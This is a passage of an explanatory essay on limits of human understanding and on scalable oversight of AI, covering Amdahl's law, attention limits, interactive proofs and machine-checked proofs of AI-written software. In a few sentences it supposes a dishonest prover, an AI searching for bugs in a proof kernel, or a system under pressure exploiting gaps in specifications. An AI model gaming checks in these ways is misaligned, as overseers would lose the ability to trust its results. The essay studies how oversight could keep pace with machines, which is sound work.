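Finally, they argue that people can keep combining mind extensions without limit. Writing helps mathematics, mathematics helps computing, and each new tool can be used with all the earlier ones. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must therefore show that no possible combination of tools, including those not yet invented, would bring people any closer to solving it. McGinn would need to know a great deal about consciousness to be that confident, yet he says people can't understand it.

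This is a good reply to McGinn's certainty, but a weaker argument for optimism. Optimists can't inspect the tools of the future either. Ten tools can be combined in 1,023 ways, but most of those combinations may be useless. The alien story also concerns a subject that people did come to understand. If there is a concept that no human can form, nobody can name it as a counterexample. Critics also haven't clearly refuted the comparison with animals. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* argues that Dennett and the philosopher Uriah Kriegel have not answered the part of it that concerns non-linguistic closure. Boudry and his co-authors accept that inquiry might one day stop, and conclude only that it is premature to predict this.

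### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

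Numerals are the easiest place to see a "jump to universality", an idea Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. If every size of number needs its own symbol, there is always a largest symbol, and beyond it people have to go back to tallying. With ten digits whose values depend on their position, people can write any whole number. Deutsch believes that human thought made a similar jump.

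Deutsch set out his argument in a 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. He argues first that a brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. Another thinker's hardware could therefore be better only in speed and memory, and people can add both. He also argues that saying a concept is beyond people, without saying why, explains nothing, and that the same could be said of any unsolved problem. He compares this to an appeal to the supernatural.

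Deutsch accepts that some problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 30 cities, it would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Better methods can handle many more cities, but the known ones also become too slow when the number of cities is large enough. Deutsch counts this as a shortage of time, not a limit on what people can understand.

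A commenter in the online discussion argues that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, because a universal computer needs infinite memory and no person has it. morningstar-daemon (2025) makes the same objection in *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*. A defender replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it, as they do with notebooks.

The reply works for calculation but is less convincing for comprehension, because running a program is different from understanding it. Another commenter says that, with an endless notebook and unlimited time, they could probably compute a certain gigantic number but would still have no idea what to make of it. Universality in computing thus supports the claim that someone who can follow rules can check any finite proof, given enough time and paper, but it doesn't show that they would understand the proof.

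*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives examples from machines. In principle, an engineer could rewrite a neural network as a vast list of "if" statements. People could read any line of it, but would understand the network no better. A chess program might give up its queen because this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies at each of 11 turns, the full justification for the move would contain 3<sup>11</sup>, or 177,147, lines of play. A person could check any one of them and still have no idea why the sacrifice worked.

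Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, as his defenders note, so his case depends mostly on the second half of his argument. He is right that "perhaps some things are beyond us" explains nothing by itself. But Fodor gives a reason why some things might be, which is that a finite mind has a structure, and nothing about that is supernatural. Deutsch could answer that a computer can imitate any structure a brain lacks, but this leaves open the original question of whether the person attached to the computer would understand what it computes. Deutsch told Patel that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

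Patel raised a more practical objection. In a national survey, 21 to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with brain damage. He thinks the rest lack knowledge and interest, like an English speaker who could learn Mandarin but never will. Patel answered that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that differences between brains matter too. Deutsch thought some unidentified factor in how adults treat children might explain this. Even if he is right, "could understand" may mean "could understand after years of learning that the person doesn't want to do".

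### How long it would take, and who would understand

The story of the aliens also shows how slow understanding can be, since people took nearly 40,000 years to prove the visitors wrong. Deutsch told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that people "will get anywhere". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder points out in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) that people may need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions in which they can solve problems at all. If they take too long, they may never be able to solve it.

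Deutsch thinks that a true artificial intelligence would be able to understand the same things as a person, though one could think much faster than the other. He proposes that people use the faster hardware to speed up their own thinking. Zheng and Meister predict that brain implants would not overcome the slowness of human thought, which gives some reason to doubt his proposal.

A soft limit could also leave people far behind. Suppose each new step in understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. If the first step takes one unit of work, the first ten take 1,023 units and the first twenty take about a million. Every step is possible, but people working at a steady rate would need about a thousand times as long to complete twenty steps as to complete ten. Even if the total work they had done doubled every year, they would gain only about one step a year. Boudry and colleagues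 give no such figures, but they expect diminishing returns. They also allow that some future theories may be so hard that only a few people, and eventually nobody, can grasp them.

They count understanding that is spread across many people as success, which is reasonable for science but may not be enough for oversight. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) argues that any finite group of people also has an inherent cognitive limit, which affects its understanding of an AI system that accurately simulates the group. But the paper's main question is whether people could ever fully comprehend the input and output of human cognition, and overseers rarely need such complete understanding.

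They do need to bring the relevant facts together. For example, an AI system might propose a plan for a power grid that schedules maintenance on some lines and closes a backup plant. One engineer studies the maintenance schedule and finds it safe as long as the backup plant is running. Another studies the closure and finds it safe as long as no lines are down for maintenance. Together, the engineers know enough to see the danger, but they will approve the plan unless somebody connects the two facts.

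## The case that a fixed mind limits every tool

The two power-grid engineers would have seen the danger if one of them had thought about both facts at the same time. Colleagues and computers can put the facts on that person's desk, but somebody still has to take them in and notice that they conflict. The case for a ceiling on human understanding starts from this last step:

1. Some of the work of understanding a result has to pass through one person's attention.
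2. Tools don't make that part of the work any faster.
3. So there is a limit to how much tools can speed up understanding as a whole.

The argument is only about speed, so someone who accepts it can still agree with David Deutsch that people could understand anything that can be explained, given enough time.

### Amdahl's law and Licklider's working week

The arithmetic comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, was sceptical of plans to build faster computers by joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions in production work were "housekeeping", such as managing data, which seemed to have to run one instruction after another. A machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the total gain in speed to between five and seven times.

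His paper has no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time that a tool can speed up, k is how many times faster the tool makes that share, and S is the overall speedup. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1 / (1 − p). If a tool can speed up work that takes 95% of a job's time, the whole job can never go more than 20 times faster.

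*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, gives a value of p for intellectual work. Licklider could find no study of how scientists spend their working hours, so he recorded his own in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, he had to calculate for several hours because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Once the results were comparable, he saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

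Licklider's 85% comes to 34 hours of preparation in a 40-hour week, which leaves 6 hours for thinking. The table shows the effect of tools that speed up only the preparation.

| Speed of preparation | Hours for the same week's work | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 23 | 1.7 |
| 10 times faster | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 times faster | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 times faster | 6.03 | 6.6 |
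| Instant | 6 | 6.7 |

The first improvements bring large gains, but a tool that speeds up preparation 1,000 times is only about one and a half times as useful as one that speeds it up ten times. Licklider took his record as a reason to build the partnership, since machines could do most of what filled his day. The record supports that conclusion, but it also suggests that the benefit would level off.

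The figure of 6.7 is much less certain than the shape of the curve. Licklider studied only himself, and he soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records. If the true share of preparation was 70%, the ceiling would be 3.3, and if it was 95%, the ceiling would be 20. The ceiling also varies from task to task. If the calculations on speech and noise took three hours and reading the result took ten seconds, instant calculation would make that task more than 1,000 times faster. Amdahl's law therefore implies that a given task has a ceiling, set by the time a person must spend thinking, but not that the ceiling is low.

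### Attention as the scarce resource

Faster preparation can also leave people with more to read than they can manage. The economist Herbert Simon gave an example in a 1971 talk, quoted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018). A foreign office's teleprinters fell behind with incoming dispatches when world events were busy, so the office replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the others who read the dispatches could deal with so many more.

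Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to a neighbour's pet rabbits, which had bred until the neighbourhood was short of lettuce (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2015). Simon also held that readers bear most of the cost of information. If a newspaper costs $3 and takes an hour to read, the total cost is $33 for someone who values their time at $30 an hour. Free printing would lower that only to $30.

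Software projects now have the same problem as the foreign office. In February 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher noted that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting for a decision. AI tools help contributors write code quickly, but reviewers still have to decide what to accept. Ronacher pointed out that when work arrives faster than people can deal with it, the queue grows until they slow the arrivals or turn some work away.

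Simon did think that a computer or a new department could reduce the load on everyone else, but only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention* quotes two ways he thought it could do this, by storing information that others would otherwise have to receive and by condensing information so it takes fewer hours to absorb. An AI assistant that turns 1,000 pages into one does both.

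But the reader of that page may understand only the summary, not the subject. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, said that paying attention includes interpreting what one sees, choosing a response and learning from the outcome, all of which draw on memory. He warned that abstractions can lose their meaning when people throw out too much of the history behind them. Condensing saves attention, but beyond some point it removes what the reader needs to judge the conclusion.

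One recent estimate suggests that attention is shrinking as well as scarce. In *The Cognitive Divergence*, Eliav (2026) calculates that the amount of text a person can take in at one sitting fell from about 12,000 words in 2004 to about 1,350 in 2026. The calculation multiplies reading speed by session length and a rereading factor. Only the reading speed comes from direct measurements. Eliav assumes that sessions shortened from about 25 minutes to about 5 and that the rereading factor fell from 2 to 1.2, and these two assumptions produce the entire decline.

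The estimate is based on observations of office workers, who stayed on one screen for an average of 150 seconds in 2004 and 47 seconds by 2016. The average then held steady until the data ended in 2020, so the 2026 figure is an extrapolation. Workers may also switch screens out of habit, rather than because they are less able to pay attention. The argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on attention shrinking, because a fixed amount would still impose a limit.

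### Limits inside the person

Limits other than attention may also be fixed. Borretti (2026), in *Human Bottlenecks*, argues that most people are held back by motivation, intelligence, knowledge and executive function (the ability to plan tasks and carry them out). These are all in the brain, where software can't change them. Borretti, who has ADHD, describes going from zero to "kind of functional" with to-do lists, calendars and timers. After that, more of these tools didn't help, but medication did.

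Borretti expects the benefit of AI as a tool for thought to level off in the same way. Nobody can make an old, weak language model perform like a recent one by surrounding it with clever software, and Borretti doubts that surrounding a person with AI would add 30 points to their effective IQ unless the AI did all the thinking. The person would be the limiting factor in a "centaur", a chess term for a person and a program playing as a team.

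Borretti also thinks people underrate knowledge because they assume they can look everything up. Claude Shannon saw that engineers could build Boolean algebra, then an obscure branch of logic, into electrical circuits. He could make the connection because he remembered the algebra. Someone who had never learned it would not have known to search for it, and would have struggled to judge an answer that used it.

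This case relies on one person's experience and an analogy with language models, but people can learn in ways that a model can't once its training is finished. Borretti also says that most people who try tools for thought have no hard problem to use them on, which could explain the disappointing results even if there is no ceiling on what the tools can do. He accepts that AI may help people acquire knowledge, which would ease one of the four limits.

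Learning also lets people build chunks, the best-known way around a small working memory. However, a chunk hides the relation between the variables it combines. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with speed, which is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables. A driver who reads speed from a dial has packed all three into one, which leaves room to think about other things. But the pointer's position doesn't show how speed depends on distance and time. A driver who planned to cover 120 kilometres in two hours, at 60 kilometres an hour, and now has only an hour and a half needs to unpack the relation to work out the new speed of 80 kilometres an hour.

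The loss is temporary, since the driver can unpack the chunk whenever necessary. But unpacking takes time, and the three variables again fill most of a working memory that holds about four. People can also split a task into steps and take them one at a time, and then the hardest step determines the load on working memory. Both methods work around the limit on how much a person can hold in mind at once by taking more time, and tools don't speed up that part of the work. A person who keeps two chunks packed will also miss a mistake that comes from a detail inside one conflicting with a detail inside the other.

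### Advantages that tools don't pass on

Machines don't share the human brain's fixed size and speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, lists the advantages he expects them to have. Electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Designers can add more components, whereas a brain has to fit in a skull. They can also copy a digital mind, edit it and perhaps let several copies share memories. Some of these advantages are forecasts, and faster components don't make a machine think proportionally faster. Still, using such a machine gives a person's own brain none of these advantages.

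In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) noted that every invention and theory in history had passed through a human mind, and he thought brain power was arguably the main limit on the rate of progress. A machine that makes discoveries by itself removes this limit from discovery, but brain power still limits people's understanding of what the machine discovers.

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that human intelligence lies mostly in shared tools and culture, which have long been improving one another. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that an advanced AI could have its tools built in, with a fast and direct connection to them. A person with a calculator has to notice that a calculation would help, type it in, read the answer and work out what it means. A machine could use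 the calculator as one step in its own thinking. Yudkowsky guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold. If he is right, Amdahl's law implies that at least about a fifth of the work gets no faster.

Adding people does not easily overcome this limit either. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum. He thinks they lost because speech is too slow for separate brains to combine their power efficiently. But one game is weak evidence, especially since Kasparov was the best player in the world.

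A brain implant could speed up the connection between person and machine, but it would not necessarily make the person think faster. Jiang explains why by separating three quantities: how many signals a device can record, how much a computer can work out from them, and how much the person can form, confirm and express. Adding electrodes directly increases the number of signals recorded but helps with the other two only up to a point.

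For a person with paralysis, the early gains from a brain implant can be very large. A basic implant may distinguish only left, right, click and stop, while a better one can follow the direction, speed and grip of an intended movement. These gains come from bypassing a damaged route out of the brain. If someone takes two seconds to decide on a sentence and eight seconds to type it, an implant that made typing instant would make them five times faster. A second implant with 1,000 times as many electrodes would not make them any faster, because they would still need two seconds to decide. The device also has to separate what the user means to say from words they are reading silently or have decided against. Software that predicts the next word can reduce the number of choices, but the user still decides what to say.

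Bostrom notes in his 2014 book that the retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and argues that sending more would do little for thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improved too. Jiang doubts that an implant could instantly give someone a skill such as playing the piano, which depends on the player's hands, muscles and practice. But Jiang leaves open whether an implant could add facts or concepts directly. If it could, people might acquire chunks of knowledge without years of study, and the claim that tools can't speed up the human part would be much weaker. Any method of changing the brain itself would also weaken that claim, since the mind would no longer be fixed.

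### Whether the human part can shrink

Computer scientists challenged Amdahl's law for assuming that the task stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so the law would allow speedups of only about 110 to 200 times on a fixed problem. The researchers achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times because they had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, as engineers do when they use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and the sequential part had not grown with them.

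Licklider would probably have done the same with a faster assistant. He admitted that he chose what to attempt, to an embarrassing extent, by whether the clerical work was feasible. With instant preparation, he could have spent his week on larger questions instead of finishing the old ones in six hours.

A new representation can also reduce the six hours. Once Licklider had plotted a graph, he saw the relations immediately, whereas he might have spent a long time finding them in columns of figures. Similarly, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one takes 99 additions, but someone who notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101 can calculate 50 × 101 = 5,050, which takes less work without faster thinking. Each time a new representation halves the human part, Licklider's ceiling doubles, from 6.7 to 13.3 and then to 26.7. Amdahl observed that engineers had overcome one bottleneck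 after another, although nobody could easily foresee how they would overcome the next.

Tools such as notebooks and spreadsheets also give people some of the memory and precision that machines have. They help more with storage and arithmetic than with comprehension, because a person has to know what to ask for, can make only one request at a time, and can relate only a few of the answers at once.

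Both sides can accept that attention has a fixed speed, as Engelbart did. They disagree over a premise that the argument at the start leaves out, which is that **the attention a problem needs grows at least as fast as the rest of the work**. Without it, the ceiling can keep rising as people take on larger problems. Suppose that preparation grows in proportion to the size of a problem, n, while the time a person must spend thinking grows as n^q. If tools make all the preparation instant, the gain on Licklider's figures is:

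S = 1 + (34/6) × n^(1 − q)

| Size of problem (n) | Thinking time stays the same (q = 0) | Thinking time grows as the square root (q = ½) | Thinking time grows in proportion (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 568 | 58 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | about 57,000 | 568 | 6.7 |

For a weather map, q is close to 0, because a forecaster can read it equally quickly whether the computer used a thousand measurements or a million. For a long contract in which any clause may alter any other, q is close to 1 or higher. In the middle column, the gain can grow without limit, but the person still falls behind. A problem 10,000 times larger needs 600 hours of thought (15 working weeks) instead of 6, even when the machine does everything else instantly.

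## The case that people need to check machine reasoning, not follow it

Those 600 hours are the time it takes to understand an answer, but confirming that an answer is right can take far less. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying primes in order takes 24 divisions, while checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. With two ten-digit primes, the same search could take hundreds of millions of divisions, and the check would still take one multiplication.

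On this view, AI oversight could work the same way. Machines would find the answers, and each answer would come with evidence that a person, or a simple program that people trust, could easily check. Oversight could then keep up with stronger machines even if human comprehension did not improve. This would work only if checking stayed easy as problems grew and machines could not produce convincing evidence for wrong answers. Computer scientists have proved that both conditions can be met for a large class of problems.

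### Checking a sum without adding it up

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful prover and a checker with little computing power. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* requires that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true answer, and that the checker will catch a lying prover with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The second requirement makes interactive proofs attractive for oversight, because the guarantee does not weaken as machines get stronger.

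The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990. In a small case, the prover claims that the four values of the polynomial g(x,y) = x + 2y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, add up to 7. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts, and 109 is the same as 8.

1. The prover adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives x + (2x + 2), so it sends 3x + 2.
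2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 5, and confirms that 2 + 5 = 7.
3. The checker picks a random value for x, say 3. Since 3x + 2 is now 11, the prover has to show that g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 11.
4. The prover sends g(3,y), which is 3 + 5y. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and confirms that 3 + 8 = 11.
5. The checker picks a random value for y, say 4, and 3 + 5y gives 23. The checker then works out g(3,4) directly as 3 + 8 + 12 = 23, and accepts the claim.

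If the prover claims that the sum is 8, sending 3x + 2 would fail immediately, so it has to send a different line, such as 4x + 2, which passes the first test because 2 + 6 = 8. Two different lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 0. If the checker picks any of the other 100 values, the prover has another false claim to defend. At x = 3, the false line gives 14, while the true total is 11. The prover must then send another false line, perhaps 3 + 8y, which passes because 3 + 11 = 14. At y = 4 this line gives 35, but g(3,4) is 23, so the checker rejects the claim.

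The prover escapes detection only if one of the two random values falls on a crossing point, and the chance of that is at most 2/101, or about 2%. With a 20-digit prime in place of 101, the chance would be less than one in a billion billion.

The checker's choices must be unpredictable. A prover that knew in advance that x would be 3 could send 23x + 43. Its values at 0 and 1 are 43 and 66, which add up to 109, or 8 modulo 101. At x = 3 the expression equals 112, or 11 modulo 101, which is the true total. The prover could answer honestly from then on, and the checker would accept the false sum of 8.

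With two variables, the checker might as well add the four numbers. With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, and a computer adding a billion a second would need about 3,000 times the age of the universe to add them all. The checker needs only 100 rounds and one value of g. Each extra variable doubles how many numbers there are to add but adds just one round, so for this kind of checking the exponent q, which set how quickly the human part of a task grows, is close to 0. The prover still has to add up the whole sum unless it knows a shortcut.

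### What the theorems promise

In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a fast checker. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

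Deciding who can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two sides of a board with stones, is a PSPACE problem. A written proof might have to give a reply to every move the opponent could make, then to every move after that, so it could be astronomically long. Shamir's theorem guarantees that a prover who knows the winner can convince a checker in a manageable number of rounds.

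It does not guarantee that anyone can build such a prover, which might need more computing power than the universe could supply. The checker also learns very little about Hex beyond who wins, and plays no better than before. This is because the protocol turns the game into a polynomial in which 0 and 1 stand for false and true, and the checker then asks about values such as 3, which have no meaning in the game.

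Under the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem of 1992, anyone who has a complete formal proof can rewrite it in a longer format that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The number of bits is the same for a proof of one page or a million pages. A correct proof always passes. If no valid proof exists, any text in its place fails each check at least half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

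Sampling works much worse on an ordinary proof. If one line in a million is wrong, a reader who checks 20 random lines has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. The special format spreads the effects of any mistake throughout the text.

Under the theorem, someone still has to find the proof and write out every step. The checker reads only a few bits of the proof, which mean nothing to a human reader, but it has to read the whole statement being proved. The prover also has to finalize the proof's text before the checker chooses which bits to read.

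Practical systems use cryptography to hold the prover to a fixed text. ZKProof (2020) notes strong evidence that, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, interactive proofs can't always be much shorter than ordinary ones. Cryptographic versions can be much shorter, but they are secure only against provers with limited computing power, so people who use them to oversee a very powerful AI would again have to worry about how powerful it is.

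### How a small program checks a proof of any length

Mathematicians and programmers who want certainty mostly use proof assistants instead, such as Lean or Rocq. In this software, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, with no need for a back-and-forth exchange.

The kernel applies a short list of rules. One of them lets it accept B if it has already accepted both A and "if A then B". To apply this rule, the kernel only has to confirm that the two copies of A match. This check takes no insight and works the same way on line 10 as on line 10 million, so a longer proof needs more computing but no more understanding. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel took about 28 minutes to accept the 17-million-line proof.

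It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because their hallucinations do no harm. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, and an AI that tries millions of proofs might find that bug. The usual defence is to run several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists checkers, two of which also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

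### The proofs about 123 software libraries

For decades, labour was the main obstacle to proving things about software. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took some 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test shows only that the program didn't crash on the inputs tried. The researchers turned each test into a stronger statement, that the program would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes.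 There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs, far too many to test. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One operating-system core | 239 compiled test programs |
| What the proofs establish | The code does exactly what its specification says | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB |
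| Lines of proof | About 200,000 | About 180 million |
| Time | About 20 person-years | A few weeks |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of test programs and the timeframe of a few weeks, and the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) gives the figure of 180 million lines. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

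The seL4 proof is stronger because it rules out software that never crashes but is useless. A no-crash proof would not rule out a library that returned an empty document for every file. Claude did prove one result closer to seL4's, that the Linux version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard.

The guarantees also apply only within a model of the computer, in which each program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor and a simplified version of Linux. The proofs do not cover faulty hardware, and Claude failed to prove some of its targets. Some of these limits may soon loosen. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a similar proof for a program on x86, a much more widely used processor type. Even so, the project shows that the labour required no longer prevents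 people from proving simple properties of ordinary software.

### Someone must understand the statement

A kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. This is the specification problem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a small example. An AI system had to translate the false step "3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51" into Lean (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). Its translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable and a kernel would be right to accept the proof.

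Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specifications are, but they also cite figures from other researchers. When one AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Descriptions of software can go wrong in the same way. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced a textbook method that had little to do with etcd's code, and its model passed every check.

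Defenders reply that a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. When Claude wrote a formal proof of it in August 2026, the only Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic.

Proofs about software need longer statements. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. If a careful reviewer read 200 lines an hour, the trusted lines would take 130 hours and the proofs would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 working years.

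A simpler system can also serve as the specification. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a processor that reorders instructions for speed never does anything that a simpler one, which runs them in order, could not. People therefore mainly need to understand the simpler processor. AI agents wrote most of the proof and found a mistake in the description of the faster processor, while the researchers themselves reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions.

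For translations, software can even generate the statement. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes existing code and generates the conditions any correct translation must satisfy. AI models then translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook, with proofs, without human help. This method works only if people already trust the original.

These replies greatly reduce how much people must understand, but they don't remove the need for understanding. In 26,000 lines of definitions, one line can change the meaning of another, and working memory limits how well a reviewer can spot this. Oversight by checking can scale only if the statements stay short, or at least easy to divide, as the machines' work grows. The statement "This program never crashes" is equally short for a small program and a huge one, but a full account of what a hospital's records system should do gets longer with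 every new duty.

### Many questions about conduct have no formal statement

For some questions, nobody knows how to write the statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car. The engine has a well-defined job, but no formula defines a good seat, because a seat's quality depends on guidelines, users' demands and taste. Keles thinks that the closer software comes to its users, the harder it is to define what makes it correct.

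Much of what people want to know about an AI system's conduct is hard to state formally. They may ask whether its medical advice was honest, whether its plan for a power grid treats two towns fairly, or whether it worked as hard on safety research as it could have. A proof checker can't answer these questions until someone defines honesty, fairness and effort precisely, and a system under pressure to pass the check could exploit any gap in the definitions.

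One reply is to prove things about an AI system's surroundings instead of its judgement. People can state exactly which files an AI agent may open, or that it can't make a payment without a signature. Proving that the software enforces these rules would limit the harm the agent could do without anyone having to define good conduct. But an agent could follow all these rules and still give bad advice. For questions that are hard to state formally, researchers have proposed other aids, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, but the decision then depends on the judge's understanding, not on a proof checker's kernel.

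### A certificate teaches nothing about the next case

Someone who has run the sum-check protocol on x + 2y + xy, with x and y each either 0 or 1, knows that the sum over all four cases is 7. If the 2y changes to 3y, they have to run it again. Someone who understands the sum can see that y is 1 in two of the four cases, so the total rises by 2, to 9. Running the protocol gave the first person a correct answer but no way to predict the answer to a similar problem.

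Defenders can reply that overseers don't need to predict the next answer if it comes with its own certificate. Checks are easy enough to repeat, and some of the work carries over from one check to the next. The same kernel checks every proof, and one definition of a crash worked for all 239 test programs.

This reply works well for a stream of similar cases but less well for new ones, because someone has to decide what the machine should prove. The researchers knew to ask for proofs about memory errors because programmers had spent decades learning how attackers exploit them. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people lack a full understanding of programs written by AI agents, and gives this as a reason for the new interest in verification. Proofs can make such programs safer to use, but they don't help the people who run the programs understand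 them. If a company starts running one of the 123 libraries in several threads at once, the theorem remains true but no longer covers what the library is doing, and someone has to know enough about both threads and the theorem to notice.

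## Whether better notation can shorten reasoning without limit

People would depend less on certificates if better notation could shrink a machine's reasoning to a size they can follow. If every notation shortened reasoning by only some limited factor, machines that reason at greater and greater length would eventually produce reasoning too long for people to follow in any notation. Mathematicians can test whether the factor is limited by comparing the length of a proof with and without a given notation.

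### Tally marks and digits

Writing a million takes a million tally marks but only seven digits, which is about 143,000 times shorter. Writing a billion takes a billion tally marks or ten digits, which is 100 million times shorter. This ratio grows without limit as the numbers get larger. Digits also shorten calculations. Multiplying 347 by 286 with tally marks requires drawing 286 rows of 347 marks and counting all 99,242, while long multiplication takes nine single-digit products and some adding.

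Digits shorten numbers so much because the names nest, with ten ones making a ten and ten tens making a hundred. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that human mathematics nests in the same way, since each definition and theorem builds on earlier ones. They prove that a few nested names can greatly expand what people can write briefly. For example, people who have a stroke for one and add signs for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 can write any number below a million with at most 54 signs. Each further sign they add to the system lets them write numbers ten times larger, using at most nine more signs per number.

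### What lemmas save

In a proof, lemmas do much of this work. A lemma is an intermediate result that people prove once and then use as often as they like. Suppose that a set contains the number 1 and that, whenever it contains a number, it also contains the next one. Proving from these two facts alone that it contains 1,048,577 takes 1,048,576 steps. With lemmas it takes 41:

1. Using the second fact twice shows that if the set contains x, it contains x + 2.
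2. Using that lemma twice shows that if the set contains x, it contains x + 4.
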